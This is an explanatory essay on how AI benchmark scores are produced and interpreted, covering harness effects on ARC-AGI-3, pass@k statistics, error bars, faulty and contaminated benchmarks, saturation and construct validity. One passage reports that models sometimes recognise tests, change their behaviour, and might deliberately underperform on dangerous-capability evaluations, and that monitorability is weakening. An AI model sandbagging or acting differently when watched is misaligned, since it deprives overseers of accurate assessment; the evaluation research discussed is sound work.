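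ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores and total costs for OpenAI's next model in both, at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

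| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The effect of thinking time on this benchmark depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard harness but makes little difference with the adapter. Even in the standard harness, a little reasoning did worse than none. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both columns, presumably because a model that plans badly has to keep playing for longer.

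Better results usually cost more. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test on a modest budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, while the winner of its public contest scored 24% at $0.20. Which is better depends on the buyer's budget. Companies also choose the effort settings in their own comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it compared the model at the "xhigh" setting with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that Astra did better at about 5% of the estimated cost per task.

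In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, where Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a higher score of 81.2% for Fable 5.2. Faisal also reported that the adapter made an even bigger difference for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness, but its scores for Astra and Argon are the ones obtained with an adapter, so Fable's probably is too. If so, Astra scores higher than Fable with an adapter but lower in the standard harness.

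The argument for treating 100% as the measure of what the model can do is that the adapter runs it the way OpenAI trained it to run and the way customers use it. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move would play badly too, and few people would judge their intelligence by the result. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this argument in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

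One argument for the 70.3% score is fairness, since every model gets the same minimal interface and differences between scores can't come from one company having better memory software. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. And it wants to keep human ingenuity out of the score. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but 0% on one unfamiliar to them.

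The Duke result is a good argument against custom harnesses but a weak one against the adapter, which nobody designed for particular games. If "can" has its usual meaning, 100% is the better answer, because a system that plays this well exists and people can use it. The 70.3% figure measures something narrower, which is how well the model plays when its own notes are its only memory. The standard harness also affects the score, so neither figure measures the model alone.

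Mixing scores from different harnesses can badly distort a trend. ARC Prize's list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which looks like a jump of 92 points in two months. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake by giving the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings as GPT-6's near-perfect run, so most of the credit for that run must go to the newer model.

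ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, or even scratch paper, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

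### One success in many attempts, or success every time

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The formula for solving at least one of many problems then also applies to repeated attempts at a single one:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts = *p*^*k*

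A system that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

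Researchers call the first quantity, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark, *pass@k*. To estimate it, they usually run the system *n* times on each task, with *n* larger than *k*, and count the correct answers, *c*. They then work out how likely it is that *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* would include at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If two of ten runs succeeded and *k* is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into the simpler formula would give 67%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this estimator in 2021 with Codex, an early programming model, which solved 28.8% of a set of coding problems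 with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

The counterpart, written *pass^k*, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. It is estimated as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), which is zero in the example above because only two runs succeeded. Shunyu Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 to test AI customer service agents, where a customer gets one attempt and can't choose the best of eight.

Pass@k measures whether the system can produce at least one correct answer in k attempts, which is useful to someone who can recognise that answer, such as a mathematician with a proof checker or a programmer with automatic tests. It is also useful to an attacker who loses nothing by failing. Without a way to recognise the correct answer, a high pass@k is of little use. On some tests it is nearly meaningless, since blind guessing on questions with four options gets a pass@10 of 94%. Pass^k, which requires all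 k attempts to be correct, measures whether someone can leave the system to work alone.

The simple formulas give wrong results when people apply them to an average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance had been 55.9% on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Most of its failures must have been on tasks it had little chance of solving, where more attempts help little. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so a larger share of its first failures were on tasks it could solve with more attempts.

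The share of questions a system answers correctly on every attempt can hide the same differences. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. The model may have had about a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 62.5%, or it may have answered 62.5% of the questions correctly every time and failed the rest every time. Its average score on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, with the highest score possible only if it answered each of the remaining questions correctly four times out of five. An office that wanted to use the model would need to know whether its failures were concentrated in certain questions, because staff could learn to avoid those questions but could not predict random failures.

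### Showing an ability and ruling one out

One good run, like the unit distance proof, can be enough to show that a system has an ability. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because it would have to fail under every reasonable way of running it, and no one can try them all. In July 2026, the standard result for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. That result was accurate, but by the end of the month the same model had scored higher when it was run differently.

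Even with every setting fixed, a run of failures doesn't show that a system can't do a task. A system that fails all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 3%, because a system with that rate would fail every attempt in about one such test in twenty. (In general, *n* failures and no successes put the rate below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.) A system with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but someone who made 1,000 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

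Safety decisions often depend on showing that a model can't do something, which is harder than showing that it can. A company that wants to release a model without special protections has to argue, for example, that the model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. It isn't enough that the model didn't do so when asked. Testers therefore try to work as hard as a determined misuser could. They may switch off the filters that ordinary users face, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's highest scores on cybersecurity tests. If thieves could steal the model, testers should also allow for further training and for harnesses that nobody has written yet. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that such improvements are hard to govern because many people can make them after a model's release.

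There is no exact point at which elicitation becomes "reasonable", but some evidence that a model lacks a capability is much stronger than other evidence. If doubling the budget, improving the tools and training the model on similar tasks all leave its score near zero, there is some reason to think it is near its limit. If each change raises the score, the testers have probably stopped too soon, and it is sensible to assume that others will get further. It also helps to try the same methods on a task the model is known to be able to do, because methods that fail there can't support a negative result elsewhere.

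All of this assumes that the model does its best when tested, which is no longer a safe assumption. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and it may underperform. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reported that Anthropic's models had sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also thinks that a model could lower its results on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people told it to or by its own choice. Testers may find signs of this in the reasoning that a model writes out, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

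How much a model's results change when it recognises a test is mostly unknown. When Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected something it did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The audits examined conduct, not ability, so the 43% can't be used to correct a capability score. A model that solves a hard problem while suspecting a test has still solved it, but a failure might mean that the model couldn't do the task, that the testers ran it badly or that it held back. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on transcripts of real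 work inside the company, but it accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

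## How a benchmark turns tasks into a score

A system's score depends on how well testers run it, but also on which questions they ask and how they mark the answers. In October 2026, the physicists Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a benchmark that comes fairly close to testing the claim that a model can do graduate physics. They gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

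### Choosing the tasks and marking the answers

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems that were relevant to current research, had a known answer that was easy to check but hard to guess, and couldn't be looked up. These sensible conditions exclude a lot of physics, including any question that nobody has answered yet. The organisers also advised contributors to publish important results instead of donating them. Most of what remains is "turn-the-crank" work, in which a physicist applies a known method to a new case. One problem is to repeat a published calculation in four-dimensional spacetime instead of five, which took one of the physicists behind the original calculation about a day.

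The organisers kept problems that AI could already solve, because they wanted a representative set. Some benchmark makers remove them. The test then stays useful for longer, but the models used for the filtering get lower scores, whatever their ability in the field.

The next choice is what counts as a correct answer. Physicists usually answer with a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. A language model could judge whether two formulas match, but it would make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues instead added numbers to the questions so that a program could mark the answers. For example, a problem about how axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light asks for the rate at two particular masses. But a good derivation with a slip in the last line scores zero, the same as nonsense. Two questions also turned out not to specify a convention, so the organisers had to accept more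 than one answer.

The answer key can be wrong too. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but when the organisers consulted the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. If 5 of 50 answers in a key are wrong, a flawless model scores 90%. Such errors hardly matter when the best model scores 30%, but matter a great deal when it scores 95%. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal cases in which the model and the expert made the same mistake.

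Rules about time and technical failures can change a score considerably. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, including when the model runs out of its allowance of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation raised that allowance tenfold in November 2025 because models kept exceeding it. When Epoch AI tested xAI's model Grok 4 on the 48 hardest problems in July 2025, connection errors interrupted eight of them, and it generally marked these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%.

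People often compare a model's score with a human score, and the result depends on which humans took the test. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of basic mathematics that OpenAI gave to an early model five years ago. Children aged nine to 12 scored 60% and the model scored 55%, so it seemed nearly as good as people. But OpenAI's researchers had written that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and 55% was poor by that standard.

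Nobody took the physics test to provide a human baseline. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but they don't believe any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra therefore did far better than any one person could. It did about as well as a panel of specialists would, each working in their own field, or slightly better after allowing for errors in the answer key.

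### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it might have got 66 or 75. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection and asks how well the model would do on all of it. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of independent questions, the typical size of the error is

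standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 61% to 79%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 questions.

Comparing two models adds their errors together. If two models score around 70% on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or 6.5 points, and the gap has to reach about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions helps, because a hard question tends to pull both scores down. If *r* is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the difference becomes

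√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 6.5 points to 4.6.

On the physics test, Astra solved all 46 problems that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, each of those three problems would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all come out the same way one time in four. The test is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than Opus at such calculations. It is very strong evidence that Astra is better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34 problems and none that Astra missed.

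Miller's main warning is about questions that come in groups. Suppose the 100 questions come from ten passages, with ten questions each, and a model answers all ten correctly if it understands the passage and none if it doesn't. The test has only ten independent results, so the standard error is 14.5 points instead of 4.6. Real tests fall between these two cases. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when ignoring the groups and 1.34 when allowing for them. DROP was about as precise as a test with 1,000 unrelated questions.

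Randomness in a model's answers adds to the error. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, one in its web app and one in Epoch AI's usual harness, but it solved only four problems in both runs. Averaging several runs reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from having too few questions. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, averaging infinitely many runs removes only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

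None of this is new to statisticians. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing AI tests, notes that every routine in the package is decades old. Even so, OpenAI published dozens of scores without error bars when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

### What the tasks are a sample of

A pollster can say who belongs to the electorate being sampled, but most benchmarks have no such defined population. No list of all theoretical physics problems exists, so Chandra and colleagues asked experts they knew, and some fields produce checkable answers more readily than others. They ended up with seven problems in quantum field theory and two in particle physics. Miller's imaginary collection makes it possible to calculate a standard error, but it consists of whatever questions the same people would have produced by the same method. The standard error doesn't measure how those questions differ from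 the ones a reader cares about, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce that difference.

The mix of questions matters because a benchmark usually reports an average. Suppose one model gets 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions right, while another gets 70% of both. The first model wins by 82% to 70% on a test that is four-fifths algebra, but loses by 58% to 70% on one that is four-fifths geometry. Neither mix is correct in general, but a company choosing a model for its help desk can draw questions at random from last year's customer enquiries. The score then estimates the share of those enquiries the model would answer correctly.

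### Faulty tests and memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had compiled it, stopped reporting results on it. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, and writes a fix. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works, and the fix has to pass all of them.

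In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things beyond what the description required, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

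The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500. The audit found a higher rate, 59.4%, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely. But even 16% was enough to make high scores unreliable. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled the release notes of the software it was repairing. When test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, researchers call this *contamination*. OpenAI looked for it by using GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's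 identification number. This proves that the models had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

Researchers can estimate the effect of contamination by writing a new test of the same kind. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had been exposed to information about those flaws. On a version using flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop in both scores may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

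OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, says that an automated review with a final human check classified 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while engineers put the figure at 34.1%. If the 27.4% had all been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 73%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, either by satisfying an unreasonable test or because the test was too lax. The engineers thought that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was that an incomplete fix could pass, so faults in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them.

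### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems all score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define this as the best models' scores being statistically alike and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are alike but low, they call it stagnation, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

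To put a number on this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, their index is

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

The "nearly half" figure is rough. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top five models score between 90% and 92% on a test with 400 questions, their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.95. Using all 400 would give 0.38. When they recalculated with the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking from most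 to least saturated changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high for a test that every model does badly on.

They then examined what the saturated benchmarks had in common:

| Property | What they found |
|---|---|
| Age | Older benchmarks were more saturated: 55% of those over five years old, 43% of those under two |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
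| Secret test questions | No clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 kept theirs secret |
| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Questions made from templates | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but mostly because these benchmarks were newer |
| Questions chosen by experts | Less saturated at a similar age |

Size and expert selection were the only two properties that seemed to keep a benchmark useful for longer. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, but it is also real, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. The evidence for expert selection is weaker. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-made benchmark that had not yet saturated, but by September five leading models each scored 97.5% or 98.5% on its first version. The sample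 included only four secret benchmarks, too few to show much about whether secrecy works. Secrecy can still prevent contamination, even if models eventually learn to solve the problems without having seen them.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath began with 50 research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for it. The hardest can take a specialist days. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model, o4-mini, had scored 6.3%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (QbitAI, 2026), a Chinese news report, said that the model had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

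The two scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI used AI to review all of FrontierMath, and the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public and don't count toward the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. The corrections may explain part of the rise in scores since 2025, but they can't explain most of it, because only 19 of the original 50 problems had errors and the early models also failed nearly all of the others.

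Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems the company could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would produce a difference in the opposite direction. That check did not cover Astra, but Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected version. It is fair to conclude that the best models can solve problems of this kind.

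A near-perfect score gives little information about how much further a model's ability extends. A model that solved every problem easily and one that barely solved them would both score about 100%. Because there are so few problems, the 95% range for Astra's success rate on similar ones runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. All the problems also have a definite answer that somebody already knew, because a program couldn't have marked them otherwise.

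Harder tests of the same type are difficult to make. In May 2026 Greg Burnham argued, in a newsletter summarised on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four convenient features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking and questions on which human experts still do better. Epoch AI gave up the last of these in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved, which it released in September. Thomas Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report the result for every problem, which gives the kind of success rate that was missing from OpenAI's announcement in May.

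Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, with one attempt and a budget of $300 for each, and four other models solved none. The same model scored 98% and 3% on two tests of advanced mathematics in the same month. Some of the difference comes from having to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture grew to 1.2 million lines when formalised. The budget also mattered, since Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI gave it more attempts and more money. AI could do more in mathematics at the time than the 3% score suggests. A week after Epoch AI published that score, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

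## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% and 3% were both for advanced mathematics, so a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to what it measures. The same problem arises when someone infers from a model's 90% score on a set of mathematics questions that it is good at mathematical reasoning. People who hear that a model reasons well will also expect it to find flaws in arguments and handle unfamiliar problems, because people who reason well usually can.

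Psychologists call a quality that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of its construct. This is hardly an issue for a typing test, which measures typing directly, but it is an issue for GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. A typical problem might describe a baker who fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells three quarters of them, and ask how many rolls are left. A program checks the final number (18).

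GSM8K's makers described the benchmark, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score may reflect weakness in either of those rather than in reasoning, and a model that had memorised the answers could score well without reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) considers GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics questions, but finds it less clear what the scores mean for logical reasoning. It also reports that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because their training data contained the original ones.

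One difficulty is that "mathematical ability" means different things to different people. A software engineer may want to know how often a model will get the calculations right in a particular program, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its mathematics resembles a person's. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a remedy proposed by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, which is to choose one precise definition of the concept for a stated purpose before building a test, and then to check the test against that definition.

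### Three accounts of validity

People who agree on the definition of an ability can still disagree about what would show that a test measures it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of this from psychology.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations with other constructs and with measurements. To validate GSM8K this way, researchers would first write down which other abilities they expect to be related to mathematical reasoning, and how closely. They might expect GSM8K scores to correlate strongly with scores on other word problems, less strongly with scores on logic puzzles, and even less with scores on history trivia. Then they would test many models. If the expected pattern appears, they have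 some evidence that GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, as their network defines it. If GSM8K scores correlate as strongly with trivia scores as with word problem scores, either the test or the network is wrong.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. Suppose a school wants a model to help pupils with their homework because it scored 95% on GSM8K. The school is assuming that the grading program marked the answers correctly, that the model would do as well on new problems, that a model able to solve a problem can also explain it, and that its remaining mistakes would do little harm. The drop on new questions is a reason to doubt that the score would hold up, and GSM8K provides no evidence about how well the model explains solutions. Marking can also be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites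 a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave a stricter account in 2004, in which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because higher temperatures make the mercury expand. For GSM8K to qualify, models would have to contain something that amounts to mathematical reasoning, and having more of it would have to cause higher scores. Correlations can't establish that, so researchers would need to find the mechanism inside the network, alter it and see whether the scores change. According to Freiesleben, they have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition. Solving a GSM8K problem involves addition, but that isn't why people call GSM8K a reasoning test.

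The accounts would disagree if some models scored higher on GSM8K only because they had memorised more mathematics questions, including those in other mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K would then correlate with the other benchmarks as the network predicted, so it would pass Cronbach and Meehl's test. It would fail Borsboom's, because memory, not reasoning, would produce the scores. For Messick and Kane, validity would depend on how the score was used. It would be useless to the school, but quite good evidence for someone trying to find out which models had trained on leaked questions. A defender of networks can rightly reply that a proper network would include results on newly written questions, which would expose the memorising, but someone has to think of including them.

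### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers address these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

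Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41% of the papers had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Just 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

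These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still contain a good test, so judging the test requires looking at its scores.

### Whether tests with the same name agree

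If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that rank high on one should rank high on the other. This is *convergent validity*. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark, which is *discriminant validity*. A benchmark needs both, because two "reasoning" tests would also agree if they both measured how well models follow instructions instead.

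Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four others on which answer formats had distorted the rankings. In one case of distortion, their instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

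On the remaining capability benchmarks, rankings under the same label agreed fairly well, which showed convergent validity. But except for summarisation, rankings under different labels often agreed just as closely, so the benchmarks had little discriminant validity.

Desai and colleagues then predicted which individual questions a model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they made one set of predictions by giving the model a single ability for both benchmarks, and another by giving it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different things, the predictions based on separate abilities should be more accurate.

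| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The bottom row shows that the method can detect a difference between refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. This difference is easy to detect, though, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

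The result could mean that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure the same ability, or that they measure distinct abilities that rise together in current models. Among children aged six to sixteen, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even though the two are different skills. Similarly, larger models tend to be better at most things, and the open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general difference. They got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, but both groups mixed small models with large ones.

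More recent data fit the second reading. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in what they had in common. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the common part seemed to shrink, but with so few models the true change could have been zero.

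Correlations across models probably can't settle whether two benchmarks measure different abilities. A better test would be to change one ability and leave the other alone. For instance, giving a model a search engine should help it much more with trivia than with logic puzzles, and if it does, the two labels refer to different things. But a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark would still be weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular, rather than better overall.

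Some labels do look wrong, though. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. They also examined BBQ, a popular test of social bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A new model that scores higher on BBQ may therefore be better at reasoning but no less biased.

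### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Instead of trusting the labels, researchers can estimate abilities from the pattern of scores across many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this with the *structured capabilities model*, a statistical model with two parts:

ability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

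task score = sum of (loading × ability) over all abilities + error

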